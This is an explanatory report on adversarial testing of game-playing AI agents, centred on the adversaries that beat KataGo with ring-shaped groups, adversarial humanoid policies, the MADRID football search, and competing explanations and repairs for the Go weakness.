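A program that chooses the environment and the opponent separately picks environment 3 and opponent C, which have the highest average regret. The regret for that combination is 0.4. The learner does worst against opponent A in environment 1, where its regret is 0.6, but averaging hides this weakness, just as it hides a rare exploit in a large pool of opponents.

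MAESTRO stores frozen copies of the learner as opponents and keeps a separate list of high-regret environments for each. Before a game, it usually selects the opponent whose list contains the highest-regret environment, but every opponent has a small minimum chance of being selected. Half the time, it trains the learner on an environment from that opponent's list. Otherwise, it tests the learner on a new random environment, without training, and adds that environment to the list if the regret is high enough.

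Samvelyan and colleagues compared MAESTRO with six combinations of older methods, each pairing random or regret-based environments with self-play, FSP or PFSP. They tested the agents in laser tag and a two-car racing game, on human-designed layouts that none of these agents had trained on. MAESTRO's agents did best overall in both games. They also beat specialists that had trained for the same number of updates on the test layout itself. During training, the laser tag mazes first became larger and denser. Once the opponents were good enough, the program shifted toward smaller mazes, where the players meet sooner.

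Samvelyan and colleagues also prove that if training reaches an equilibrium in a two-player zero-sum game where both players see everything, the learner plays a Nash equilibrium in every environment that the curriculum uses. But they do not establish when training would reach that equilibrium, and players in both test games see only part of the game. The proof also assumes that the curriculum can choose from all possible opponents, whereas the program can choose only from past versions of the learner.

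Regret is also hard to estimate, because nobody knows the best policy. In laser tag, the program subtracts the learner's current expected score from the highest score the learner has ever achieved in that environment. If the learner has lost every game there and its expected score is also that of a loss, the estimated regret is zero, even if a better policy would win easily. The program then treats a serious weakness the same way as a layout in which nobody can win.

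### Why a curriculum can stall

Hide-and-seek shows why an autocurriculum does not guarantee robustness. For about 270 million games, the hiders locked away the ramps but left boxes unlocked. Any seeker that knew how to ride a box could have exploited this, but none did, so the hiders had no reason to fix it. By the end of that period, the weakness had been present for about 70% of training.

Competition creates pressure only through strategies that an opponent uses. If the seekers stop exploring, the hiders keep winning and have nothing new to learn, while no small change would help the seekers. Both sides are then at a local optimum, where no small change improves their results, although a larger one would. From the outside, this looks the same as a game in which both sides have found their best strategies.

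The usual measurements do not show which it is. OpenAI points out that the reward can stay level either because both sides are improving equally or because neither is. Ratings against older versions can distinguish these two cases, but not a new strategy from a more polished old one. Counting how often agents move or lock objects reveals some new strategies, though only if they change a behavior that someone chose to count. Stanley and Miikkulainen faced a similar problem when they designed a duel between two simulated robots for *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2004). They wanted a contest in which they could readily measure how sophisticated the strategies had become.

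Intervening in the run gives better evidence. One option is to help the losing side, for instance by starting some seekers on top of a box. If the seekers learn to ride it and keep winning after the help ends, the run had stalled because of poor exploration. Another option is to repeat the run with larger batches or more varied layouts and see whether a further stage appears.

Researchers can also search for situations that a trained agent handles badly. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* describes MADRID, which does this for a football program called TiZero. MADRID groups situations by which of 160 areas of the pitch the ball is in, makes small changes to stored situations, and keeps those in which TiZero does much worse than another policy would. This comparison can reveal weaknesses even in situations where TiZero has never done well.

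The most direct test is again to train a new attacker against the frozen agent. The Baker, Bansal, Jaderberg and Samvelyan teams do not report testing their finished agents this way, but other researchers later trained attackers that beat Bansal's wrestling agents.

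## Testing a finished agent by training an attacker against it

A tester can look for weaknesses that training missed by freezing the finished agent, called the victim, and training a new opponent, called the adversary, solely to beat it. This closely resembles training an exploiter in a league, except that the victim no longer learns from its defeats.

### The procedure

1. Freeze the victim as people will actually use it, with the same network, rules and amount of search.
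2. Decide what the adversary may know. With black-box access, it sees only the victim's actions. With gray-box access, it can also run the victim's network on any input. With white-box access, it can read the network's weights.
3. Set a compute budget, preferably as a share of what the victim's own training cost.
4. Train the adversary only in games against the victim, and reward it only for winning.
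5. Pick the best version of the adversary and play new games with it. Report its win rate at each level of victim search, the number of games and the cost of training.
6. Play the adversary against other opponents, including weak ones.

Without step 3, anyone could "attack" a Go program by training a stronger one for longer. Step 6 also guards against mistaking a stronger player for an exploit. Wang and colleagues looked for a loop in which the adversary beats the victim, the victim beats some ordinary player, and that player beats the adversary. A generally stronger adversary would not produce such a loop. Step 5 uses new games because the best of many saved versions probably scored well partly by luck.

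### Why a failed attack proves little

A successful attack gives only a lower bound on exploitability, and a weak adversary can leave that bound far below the true value. Timbers and colleagues measured this gap in small games by comparing their adversary with exact best responses. Their adversary, which combined reinforcement learning with tree search, found 93% of a trained agent's true exploitability in Leduc poker and 97% in Liar's Dice. In a larger poker game, it won only 69% of what could be won from a player who matches every bet, while an older method with a hand-written poker rule won 99%.

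Timbers and colleagues had less success in chess. Their adversary learned to beat a version of the chess program saved after 50,000 training updates, but it failed against versions saved after 100,000 or more. They think it never won a game against these later versions and so had nothing to learn from. Even with search, the chess program could not beat the chess engine Stockfish above level 5, so the adversary's failure showed only that this training run had not found a winning strategy.

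In Go, the same method succeeded at every level of search tested, although more search made the victim slower to exploit. The adversary kept playing until the board was nearly full, and then both sides passed. It won only because the computer rules counted its dead stones as alive. According to Wang and colleagues, a later version of this attack won 90% of games against the victim without search and 65% at 800 visits.

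### Humanoids that lose to an opponent on the ground

In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), Gleave, Dennis and colleagues trained adversaries against the simulated wrestlers, runners and footballers that Bansal and colleagues had released. Each adversary had black-box access to its victim and trained for 20 million steps, less than 3% of the 680 million to 1,360 million steps used to train the victims. Training each adversary took about eight hours on four processor cores.

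In one game, a runner tries to reach a finish line and a blocker tries to stop it. The adversary plays the blocker but never stands up. It collapses into a contorted position, and the runner usually falls over without being touched. The adversary won 86% of games, compared with 47% for an ordinary trained blocker.

To find out why, Gleave and colleagues "masked" the runner by replacing what it saw of its opponent's position with a fixed, typical starting position:

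| Blocker | Wins against the normal runner | Wins against the masked runner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 47% | 78% |
| Adversary | 86% | At most 1% |

Hiding the opponent from the runner made the runner worse against an ordinary blocker but almost immune to the adversary. This is strong evidence that the adversary wins by affecting what the runner sees, because a physical obstacle would still work against a runner that couldn't see it. Unfamiliar behaviour alone doesn't explain the wins against runners and wrestlers, since opponents that moved at random or lay motionless won less than 1% of those games, although they won up to half of the penalty shoot-outs.

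The attack did not work everywhere. A wrestler loses if it falls, so the wrestling adversary knelt in the middle of the ring instead. One victim fell over in 88% of games while trying to tackle it, but against two others the adversary won only 62% and 45% of games, less often than ordinary opponents did. Adversaries with four-legged bodies did badly. Gleave and colleagues suggest that a body with fewer joints gives the adversary less control over what its victim sees.

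### How the Go adversary trains and searches

These humanoids were clumsy compared with people, so their failures might have reflected generally poor training. KataGo was a much harder target. Wang and colleagues gave their adversary gray-box access to KataGo, which anyone who downloads the program has.

In victim-play, the adversary plays against a frozen victim, KataGo, and learns only from its own moves. If it learned from both sides' moves, as in self-play, it would learn to imitate KataGo.

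The search also differs from the one in ordinary self-play, where a Go program normally uses its own network to predict the other side's moves. The adversary's search uses its own network on its own turns but samples the victim's moves from the victim's network. An ordinary search would reject a plan that works only if KataGo ignores an obvious threat, because it would predict a sensible reply. The adversary's search can favor that plan if KataGo's network usually ignores the threat.

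This prediction is accurate only for a victim without search, because it uses the network's first suggestion. A more exact variant runs the victim's own search whenever the victim has to move, which takes a lot of compute. If the adversary examines 600 positions and simulates 100 victim visits at each, it needs about 60,000 extra visits to choose one move.

The adversary starts with random weights and could easily have failed in the same way as the chess adversary, but two parts of its training help it. First, KataGo's training method, which the adversary also uses, includes extra prediction tasks, such as which player will own each point on the board, so the adversary can learn something from games it loses. Second, its opponents get stronger gradually. In the longer of the two training runs, the first opponent was an early KataGo network without search. Whenever the adversary won more than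 half its games, it moved on to a later network. Once it reached the newest network, it played against that network with increasing amounts of search, up to 131,072 visits, and had to win 75% of its games before each increase.

### The passing exploit and its patch

The first adversary was trained against KataGo playing without search and won 99.9% of its games. Training took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 data-centre graphics processor, or 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo.

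The adversary secures one corner and scatters stones over the rest of the board. Human players would consider these stones dead, so KataGo passes as if it had won. The adversary then passes too, and because the computer rules count its scattered stones as alive, KataGo gets no points for the empty regions they border. In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. After KataGo's last move before passing, its network predicted that it would win by an average of 134.5 points, but it lost by an average of 86.

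KataGo lost these games through a genuine mistake under the rules it was supposed to follow. Wang and colleagues used rules that KataGo had trained on, and they switched off its options for playing in a more human way. The mistake was shallow, though, because KataGo no longer lost to this adversary with 32 visits or more.

The researchers then patched KataGo so that it could not pass while it had legal moves outside its own secure territory. The adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. The patched version won 46% of games against the unpatched one, so the patch barely affected KataGo's ordinary play.

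The patch also introduced a new weakness. In a standoff known as seki, whichever side moves first loses its stones, so the right move is to pass. The patched KataGo could not pass and had to play on and lose its stones, and another adversary learned to set up these standoffs. An attack on a patched program therefore also needs testing against the original, in case it works only because of the patch.

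### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues repeated the procedure against the patched KataGo. The new adversary found a different weakness, the ring-shaped groups described earlier. It used 600 visits a move in all these tests:

| KataGo's visits per move | Version | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | Patched | 1,048 | 100% |
| No search | Unpatched | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Patched | 1,052 | 95.7% |
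| 4,096 | Unpatched | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | Unpatched | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | Unpatched | 50 | 72% |

The patch clearly doesn't cause KataGo's losses. More search helps KataGo, but 10 million visits is impractical because each move takes over an hour on a powerful home computer. The result at that level is also less precise, since it comes from only 50 games, and the adversary's true win rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 83%.

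To test whether more search would prevent these losses, the team's Go expert picked ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. With 500,000 visits, KataGo chose a winning move in eight of the ten positions. But an adversary trained against more search sets traps that take more search to avoid. In five positions from games that KataGo lost at 1 million visits, it still chose a losing move with a billion visits.

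The adversary's win rate also depends on how much training it gets. These figures are for the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits:

| Adversary's training (V100 days) | Share of KataGo's training compute | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 750 | 4.7% | 65% |
| 1,206 | 7.6% | 94% |
| 2,223 | 14.0% | 96% |

A tester who had stopped at 0.13% of KataGo's training compute, the amount used for the passing attack, would probably have missed this weakness. The full run took about a million games, less than 2% of the number KataGo trained on, but it used 14% as much compute as KataGo's training because KataGo searched so deeply in many of the games.

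KataGo was even more exploitable than the final win rates suggest. The adversary lost nine of 50 games against KataGo at 1 million visits, five of them after making a mistake in a winning position. The adversary's search modeled KataGo as playing without looking ahead. When the researchers had it simulate KataGo's search with 100 visits at each turn, it found the right move in three of those five positions, and with 100,000 visits it did so in all five.

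### One game, move by move

Wang and colleagues describe a game in which KataGo plays Black at 1,600 visits and the adversary plays White. White opens badly, and by move 10 KataGo estimates its own chance of winning at over 90%. A strong human player would also much prefer Black's position.

At move 20, White starts to build a square of four stones in one quarter of the board. By normal standards these stones are dead, because Black can surround them and they have no room to make two eyes. White plays most of its other stones near the edges, so Black takes control of the centre.

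At move 74, White begins to use the four "dead" stones. Black's stones form a ring around them, and White starts to build a wall around that ring. Over more than 100 moves, White closes the wall while Black plays elsewhere. Black could save the ring with simple moves that, according to the team's expert, someone who has played Go for a few months might find.

Black's last chance to save the ring comes just before White's move 189. The game continues for another 109 moves, but Black has lost too many stones and too much territory to recover.

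The plan doesn't always work. The expert studied ten games that the adversary lost, and each contained a ring or something very close to one. In four of them, the adversary could have captured the ring but failed to. In the other six, KataGo broke through the wall or connected the ring to other stones, often with moves it might have played anyway. The attack also needs space. On boards smaller than 12 by 12, the adversary did not build rings or win.

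### People who beat the adversary, and people who copy it

The novice who beat the cyclic adversary was Tony Wang, one of the researchers. He won by 36.5 and 65.5 points, according to *Human games*, a page on the project's website. The adversary was at some disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's moves instead of Wang's. But it also plays badly against people on a public server, where it has a beginner's ranking.

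Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games and then used it without computer help. Pelrine beat KataGo at 100,000 visits and won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, then the strongest program available on the KGS server. In the remaining game, Pelrine captured the ring, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win. Pelrine also beat JBXKata005 after giving it a handicap of nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a top professional would almost never lose.

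These games show that the exploit is a general plan that a person can understand and adapt. Pelrine could not run the opponent's network while playing, and JBXKata005 used a custom version of KataGo.

Other Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Pelrine beat Leela Zero, which is also open-source, at 100,000 visits and won six of nine games against it at 4,096. Wang and colleagues tested their adversary on other programs without retraining it, and it won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo.

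These low win rates give no useful bound on exploitability, because even an equilibrium player could lose half its games. But they are far too high for such a weak player. On the usual Elo scale, a player who wins 3.5% of games is about 580 points below their opponent. If the opponent is a program stronger than any human, that player would be a strong professional. The adversary is a beginner by every other measure, so it must be exploiting a weakness that these programs share with KataGo. The adversary's search was also still predicting KataGo's moves, so one trained against either of the other programs would probably do much better.

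### Are these programs superhuman?

Wang and colleagues base their estimate that KataGo is superhuman on ELF OpenGo, which won all 20 of its games against four professionals ranked in the world's top 30. They also note that KataGo had been public since 2019 and that, as far as they know, nobody had exploited these weaknesses before. In the forum post mentioned earlier, the writer rejects the label "superhuman" because strong human players can learn the exploit.

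It isn't convincing to defend the label on the grounds that people needed a computer to discover the attack. Professionals learn much of their modern opening play from computers too, and their wins still count as human wins. A better defence is that the contest is uneven, because a human champion who lost to the ring trick would study the game and avoid it next time, whereas a frozen program can fall for it repeatedly. However, a program that people download and run is frozen in this way.

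The disagreement is mainly about whether the human opponent may study the program first. An ordinary rating assumes no special preparation, and by that standard KataGo is superhuman. If "superhuman" means that no person can reliably beat it, Pelrine's results show that the versions available in 2023 were not. "Superhuman in ordinary play" describes those versions accurately because it excludes games against someone deliberately looking for a weakness.

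### The 2026 match and Ke Jie's remarks

In July 2026, Shin Jinseo, the world's top-ranked Go player, beat KataGo 2–1 in Seoul, but he started each game with two handicap stones, an advantage of roughly 17 or 18 points. KataGo was also limited to 20 seconds a move on four consumer graphics cards and could not compute while Shin was thinking, according to 羊城晚报's *第三次围棋“人机大战”开打* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report. Shin had five hours a game and said that in practice he had never won with only two stones.

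Shin apparently didn't use the cyclic attack. 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026) explains that after losing the first game, he chose a long opening sequence in the second that left less of the board open, and won by 4.5 points. In the third, he followed a plan to avoid fights and hold territory, and won by 11.5 points, according to 观察者网's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026). The cyclic attack does almost the opposite, giving up territory early and depending on the capture of one huge group. The match is therefore evidence about KataGo's ordinary strength, and suggests that even the best human player needs a substantial head start.

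In an August 2026 livestream reported in 三言财经's *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026), Ke Jie, who lost 3–0 to DeepMind's AlphaGo in 2017, said that people can now beat the strongest Go programs by pretending to be clueless and playing messy moves, even after giving the program nine stones. He said that researchers first used a very weak program to beat a strong one, and that people then found they could do it too.

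This sounds like the 2023 attack, so it probably isn't a new discovery. The article includes no game records and loosely calls the opponent AlphaGo, so it doesn't show which current programs still lose this way. KataGo's developers had been training it on ring positions since December 2022.

### Searching for losing situations without an adversary

Training an adversary takes a lot of compute, and it usually produces one way of winning. *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity* (Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues, 2024) presents MADRID, the search for football positions described earlier, which looks for many different mistakes without training anything. Its target, TiZero, had trained for 45 days.

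MADRID compares TiZero with 51 reference policies: 48 earlier versions of TiZero and three simple programs that come with the game. For a starting position θ, it estimates how much better a reference policy π_R does than TiZero, π_T, when each plays against TiZero:

$$\text{Regret}(\theta) \approx V^{\theta}(\pi_R, \pi_T) - V^{\theta}(\pi_T, \pi_T)$$

V is 1 if the first team scores, −1 if it concedes and 0 if neither happens within 128 steps, a small part of a 3,000-step match. MADRID averages the results of four attempts at each position. It stores the position with the highest regret for each combination of reference policy and area of the pitch.

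On random positions, TiZero did slightly better than the reference policies. On the positions MADRID selected, a weaker policy did better than TiZero about 90% of the time, and the reference policies scored against TiZero about 70% of the time. Since these policies are weaker overall, their success shows that TiZero's poor results in those positions were avoidable.

The worst cases revealed several faults in TiZero. It passed to players who were clearly offside and sometimes shot into its own goal. Its defenders also struggled against an opponent who ran slowly with the ball, because they always sprinted and tried to block instead of tackling.

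Some of these faults are more useful to an opponent than others. Anyone playing against TiZero can choose to run slowly, but the positions that lead to own goals might never arise in a real match, because MADRID places all the players itself.

MADRID can also miss a weakness that all its reference policies share, because none of them would then do better than TiZero. The risk is serious when most of the reference policies are earlier versions of the same program. The cyclic adversary beat older KataGo networks as well as the newest one, so a similar search that used those networks as references could easily have missed the ring weakness.

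## Finding out why self-play missed the weakness in Go

The cyclic attack shows where KataGo goes wrong but not why, and the right repair depends on the cause. If KataGo has simply seen too few rings, its developers can add more of them to its training games. If its network has no good way to recognise a ring, more games will help only so much, and the network itself may have to change. Researchers have suggested four explanations, and more than one may be partly true:

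| Explanation | What it predicts | Repair it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Rarity: large rings seldom arise when both sides play well | The network misjudges other rare shapes too, and improves once it trains on more rings | Add ring positions to training |
| Failed generalisation: knowledge of ordinary groups, or of one ring, does not carry over to other rings | Training fixes familiar rings, but new variants still work | Far more varied examples, or a method that learns more from each one |
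| Architecture: convolutional networks learn a local counting rule that fails on rings | Networks without convolutions judge rings correctly | A different kind of network |
| Identical opponents: in self-play, both sides share the same misjudgement | Networks that learn from other players' games judge rings correctly | A league or another source of varied opponents |

### How rare rings are

In comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, KataGo's developer David Wu estimated that large rings whose survival is in doubt occur in less than 0.1% of games. In top professional play, a notable case comes up only every few years and usually makes the Go news.

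KataGo's training offers a test of this explanation. Its developers began starting up to a few tenths of a percent of its self-play games from positions that already contained rings. Within two months, the network's move probabilities and evaluations had changed dramatically in many such positions, and they were still improving. Wu infers that rings were much rarer in self-play before this change, because otherwise the network would already have learned about them.

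KataGo also misjudges rare positions that don't involve rings. In the Go Magic interview *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*, Wu describes a famous problem from the early 1700s in which a group of more than a dozen stones is in atari, but capturing it at the wrong moment loses the wider fight. He says a program trained only on normal games is "basically hopeless" at it. After Wu trained a version of KataGo on that one position for a week, it followed most of the human analysis and found some new moves.

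But rarity can't be the whole explanation. KataGo's 2022 network had learned from more than 50 million games. If only one in 10,000 of them contained a large ring in danger, the network would still have had 5,000 examples. Wu says that people usually pick up the idea quickly once someone explains it, so the network seems to learn much less from each example than people do.

### Wu's counting theory

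Wu's theory of what the network learned instead is based on how a convolutional network processes the board. Each layer computes new values for every point from the 3-by-3 block around it, so information moves one point per layer and takes many layers to cross the board.

This makes it natural to count a group's liberties by passing subtotals from stone to stone. If ℓ_i is the number of liberties next to stone i, the subtotal that goes from stone i to its neighbour j is

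$$m_{i \to j} = \ell_i + \sum_{k \neq j} m_{k \to i}$$

where k runs over the other stones of the group next to i. Each stone's final count is its own liberties plus everything that arrives from its neighbours.

In a line of 24 stones with three liberties in total, each next to a different stone, the subtotals travel to the ends and stop, and every stone ends up with the correct count of three. If the ends are joined to form a ring, the subtotals keep going round. After one lap in both directions, a stone with no liberties of its own has a count of six, and after a second lap it has twelve. In a capturing race, where two groups each try to capture the other first, a ring with three liberties would then look much safer than it is.

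In real positions, one empty point can touch several stones of a group, and Wu's version corrects for that. To handle rings as well, the network would have to keep track of which stones it had already counted. Programmers often make the same mistake when they write code that explores a network of connections without recording the places already visited. Such code works on branching shapes but fails on loops. In the forum thread *Ars Technica article about go*, Wu says that the simple method works on more than 99.9% of natural games, so training puts little pressure on the network to learn a harder one. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, cause no trouble because a few layers can process the whole ring at once and such rings appear in nearly every game.

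Wu tested part of this by editing boards. Breaking the ring usually made the misjudgement disappear, even when the group inside was still surrounded. It made no difference whether the ring's liberties were on the outside or shared with the group inside. This is good evidence that the closed loop matters, but weaker evidence for double counting, because breaking a ring also turns it into a more familiar shape, which the network should judge better even if the misjudgement came from rarity.

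Wu was more than 70% confident that convolutions and scarce data together were the main reason, but acknowledged that this had not been directly confirmed. Directly confirming it would require finding the counting rule inside a network. A researcher who had studied Leela Zero's network wrote in the same discussion that one group had looked at a problem related to liberty counting but hadn't got very far.

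KataGo's main networks misjudge rings even though they contain components that combine information from the whole board within a single layer. A simpler architectural explanation, that the network can't connect distant parts of the board, therefore does not fit them. It may apply to very small networks. KataGo's *Extra Networks* warns that one with only six blocks of layers has too few to cover the whole board and may be unusually weak with very large groups, but the main networks are much deeper.

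### Why one ring teaches little about the next

Part of the difficulty is that a ring can be involved in many different fights. The ring, the group inside it and the group around it each have their own liberties. Some liberties are shared, eyes of different sizes count differently, and a fourth group may be involved. If each of the three groups can have between one and ten liberties, there are 1,000 combinations. If the ring and the inner group can also each have no eye, a small eye or a large one, there are 9,000.

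Ordinary capturing races are just as varied, but self-play produces them constantly. If the network could handle rings as a variation on those races, it would need few extra examples. Wu told Go Magic that the network instead extrapolates from ordinary groups and gets rings wrong.

One example is a rule of thumb for false eyes, which look like eyes but don't keep a group alive. An eye is usually false if the opponent holds at least two of the four points diagonal to it. But in a ring, two eyes that look false under this rule can keep the whole group alive, a shape Go players call a two-headed dragon. The rule can therefore make a living ring look dead. This doesn't explain the attack, which relies on a doomed ring looking safe, but it shows that more than one ordinary rule breaks down on rings.

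KataGo's later training supports this explanation. According to Wu, extra examples corrected KataGo's judgment of the vast majority of positions it used to get wrong, but it still misjudges particular combinations. Tseng and colleagues found the same when they trained networks against a series of attackers. New attacks succeeded by changing details, such as the size of the ring or the shape of the group inside, that hardly affect how difficult the position is for a person.

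### Replacing the convolutions

KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all misjudge rings, but all three use convolutional networks and learned by self-play, so comparing them can't show whether the type of network or the training method is responsible. Tseng and colleagues separated the two by building a Go program around a vision transformer, a type of network in which every layer can combine information from any two points on the board. Before this experiment, Wu had said that a transformer could turn out either better or worse.

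The new program had 16 layers and trained for 563 days of computing time on a V100 graphics processor. It followed a recipe similar to KataGo's and learned only from its own games, so it could not have inherited the weakness by imitating a convolutional program.

The project page *Vision transformer* gives the agent an estimated rating of 3,877 at 32,768 visits, comparable to the best professionals. The agent also ranked among the top players on the KGS server and won two of three games against professionals.

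It still lost to ring attacks:

| Opponent | Transformer's visits per move | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original cyclic attacker, without retraining | 512 | Attacker won 2.5% of games |
| Cyclic attacker fine-tuned against the transformer | 65,536 | Attacker won 78% of games |
| Kellin Pelrine, using a ring attack by hand | 65,536 | Pelrine won the one published game |

The first result is more significant than its small size suggests, because this attacker loses to amateurs and had never trained against a transformer. The network also evaluated rings incorrectly on boards as small as 11 by 11.

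The fine-tuned attacker tends to fill the board and build small groups inside the ring. In one game, the transformer captured the group inside its ring, but the attacker moved back into the empty space and built another. By move 283 the ring could no longer be saved, and the attacker captured it 52 moves later.

The experiment shows that a network can have this weakness without convolutions. This rules out the strongest version of the architectural explanation, that replacing the convolutions would be enough to fix it. Convolutions may still make rings harder to learn. Double counting also remains a possible cause, because a transformer could learn a similar shortcut in a different way.

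The size of the experiment also limits the conclusion. Going by the compute shares that Wang and colleagues report, KataGo's training took nearly 16,000 V100 days, and the transformer's took about 3.5% as much. Tseng and colleagues leave open whether a much deeper transformer or some other design would do better. The successful attacker started from one that already built rings, so we can't tell from this experiment whether rings are the transformer's easiest weakness to find.

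In one of the professional games, Ryan Li beat the transformer after it misplayed the "flying dagger", a complicated corner opening that had also troubled earlier Go programs. KataGo had overcome this by training on hand-made positions, which were not used to train the transformer. Li agreed to avoid the opening in a rematch, and the transformer won. This is only one pair of games, but it is a second case of an old weakness reappearing in a new type of network trained in the same way.

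### A hybrid that resists rings better

Architecture affects how severe the weakness is. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju et al., 2025) compared a ten-block convolutional network with ResTNet, which replaces three of the ten blocks with transformer blocks. Both learned from the same million games between strong human players.

The researchers then had each network play the original cyclic attacker 30 times from each of 24 positions that already contained rings. The attacker won 70% of its games against the convolutional network and 24% against ResTNet.

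They also asked both networks who would own the stones of the ring at the end of the game. The error ranged from 0 for a confident correct answer to 4 for a confident wrong one, and averaged 2.58 for the convolutional network and 1.07 for ResTNet. If all the answers were confident, the convolutional network would have been wrong about 65% of the time and ResTNet about 27%, roughly in line with their losses.

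Since both networks were trained on the same games, the difference must come mainly from their design. ResTNet seems to generalise better to rings, but it still lost about a quarter of games to a very weak player, which is a poor result even from difficult starting positions. The attacker was also a fixed program trained against KataGo. An attacker fine-tuned against ResTNet would probably win more often, as happened with the vision transformer.

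The convolutional network learned from human games rather than self-play, yet it also lost most of its games from ring positions. Human games, like self-play games, contain very few large rings, so having few examples seems to be enough to cause the weakness, even without self-play.

### KataGo's own transformers

The KataGo project released its first official version with transformer networks on July 29, 2026, and described them as stronger and more efficient than all its earlier models. On August 25, it announced that it would soon switch self-play to these networks. Three weeks later, it reported that training problems were probably still limiting their strength.

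No one appears to have published a test of these networks on ring positions. AI Sensei, a service that analyses Go games, reports "fewer misreads in complicated fights" since it adopted them, but mentions no test on rings.

Even a good result would be hard to interpret, because KataGo's training already includes ring positions and any improvement might come from those positions instead of the new design. Separating the two effects would require training both types of network on the same games, with and without the ring positions. The test would also need a new attacker, because the original one already fails against KataGo's later convolutional networks.

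### The gift error has a different cause

Tseng and colleagues also found a weakness that doesn't involve rings. In their "gift attack," KataGo needlessly plays a stone that lets the attacker capture two. KataGo then needs to capture one stone back, but the superko rule against repeating positions forbids it, so a dead attacking group comes back to life.

This mistake is strange because KataGo trained with superko rules and its input marks the moves those rules forbid. The gift would not benefit KataGo even if superko did not apply.

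Wu checked the network's raw outputs and found that its predictions in these positions don't change when the superko rule does. Wu's best guess is that the network overgeneralises from normal games. Similar shapes come up reasonably often in those games, but a different order of moves makes the exchange harmless, and the superko rule almost never affects which move is best. The network has therefore trained on many of these shapes but hardly any in which the rule matters.

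Search corrects this error more easily because KataGo only has to look two or three moves ahead to find that it can't recapture. With a ring, the decisive mistake may come dozens of moves before the capture, and a search that stops before the capture still relies on the network's wrong evaluation. Extra search is therefore a reasonable defence against the gift attack but a weak one against rings.

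### Playing against an identical opponent

With convolutions ruled out as the root cause, Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play. They suggest that playing an opponent with the same strength and reasoning discourages exploration, so the network can settle on a method of judging groups that works only against itself.

Self-play could miss this weakness because KataGo plays against a copy of itself. If it evaluates its ring as safe, the copy does too and has no reason to spend many moves surrounding it. The ring survives, and the result of the game seems to confirm that it was safe.

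However, KataGo's extra training counts against the idea that an identical opponent prevents learning. KataGo was still playing itself in the games that started with rings on the board, yet its evaluations improved. Probably one side found the capture once it was only a few moves away, and the network then learned from the result. The main fault of self-play seems to be that it rarely produces such positions.

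A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* suggested that architecture and training could jointly explain the weakness. Suppose a network can't recognise rings in general but can learn to defend against them in one corner. When an exploiter moves to the next corner, the network adapts but forgets how to defend the first, and the cycle continues around the board indefinitely. Tseng and colleagues' experiments with repeated attacks match only half of this prediction. New ring attacks kept working because the defended networks failed to generalise to them, but the networks had not forgotten their earlier training and, with a modest amount of search, could usually still beat the earlier attackers.

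The best-supported explanation is therefore that self-play produces few rings and the network generalises poorly from those it sees. The network's design affects how much it learns from them.

If that is right, varied opponents should help only if some of them build rings. Tseng and colleagues mention populations of opponents and PSRO as possible remedies but don't test them. No one appears to have published a controlled experiment with a league in Go. One could test this by training the same network twice with equal compute, once by self-play and once with exploiters, and then comparing how much training a new attacker needs to beat each version.

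The exploiters would need a lot of compute. After 164 V100 days of training, the original attacker could beat KataGo without search, but it was not yet using rings, and it needed several times as much training to win most of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. A Go league that restarted its exploiters after a fixed number of steps, as AlphaStar's did, might never encounter a ring attack, so its failure would be only weak evidence that leagues with longer exploiter runs would also fail.

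## Repairing a known weakness and testing the repair

An agent trained on the mistakes that an attacker exploits usually stops losing to that attacker. But someone can then mount an adaptive attack, which means training or fine-tuning an attacker against the repaired agent. Tseng and colleagues did this to two repairs of KataGo's weakness with rings. The repairs had stopped the old attackers but did not stop the new ones.

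### What a robust Go program should do

Tseng and colleagues propose three standards. Under the first, a program must not make losing blunders that a person would avoid. The test uses a hypothetical observer who knows how the game will go and can hand individual decisions to a person of ordinary skill. The program fails if that person, without hindsight, would consistently and deliberately get a much better result. The better choice has to be deliberate because some beginners rush to capture stones that are already dead, which can spoil a ring attack by accident. They will drop this habit as they improve.

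The second standard is that a successful attacker should be expensive to train. For a program π, the cost is

$$R_p(\pi) = \min_{T}\,\{\text{compute}(T) : \text{the attacker trained by } T \text{ wins at least } 1-p \text{ of its games}\}$$

where T ranges over all training methods and the attacker may use no more compute per move than π does. Nobody can try every method, so a successful attack shows only that the minimum cost is no higher than what the attacker spent. At a win rate of 50%, the minimum can't exceed the cost of training π, because repeating that training produces an equal opponent. Someone who has a copy of π's network can reach 50% with no training at all.

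Even when these attackers win less than half their games, their wins are evidence of a weakness in the program, because the attackers are so weak. Their networks have about 1 million parameters, while KataGo's 2022 network has 47 million.

The third standard, which Tseng and colleagues call more speculative, is that extra search should correct the program's errors. They compare the attacker with a copy of the victim limited to 512 visits, which the victim beats more often as it searches more. If the victim needs more search to beat the attacker than to beat the copy, search is not correcting the weakness efficiently. All the repaired programs had this problem against their strongest attackers.

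### Starting games from ring positions

In December 2022, KataGo began playing 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the original ring attack. Wu added more positions as online players found other kinds of rings, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent. From each position, KataGo plays both sides as usual and learns from the result. It uses the same technique for other rare situations, and starts about 14% of its self-play games from specially chosen positions.

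In an *Ars Technica* article about Go, Wu described the change as a very early experiment to see whether a tiny percentage of ring positions would force the network to learn them. The original attacker had made it much easier to generate examples.

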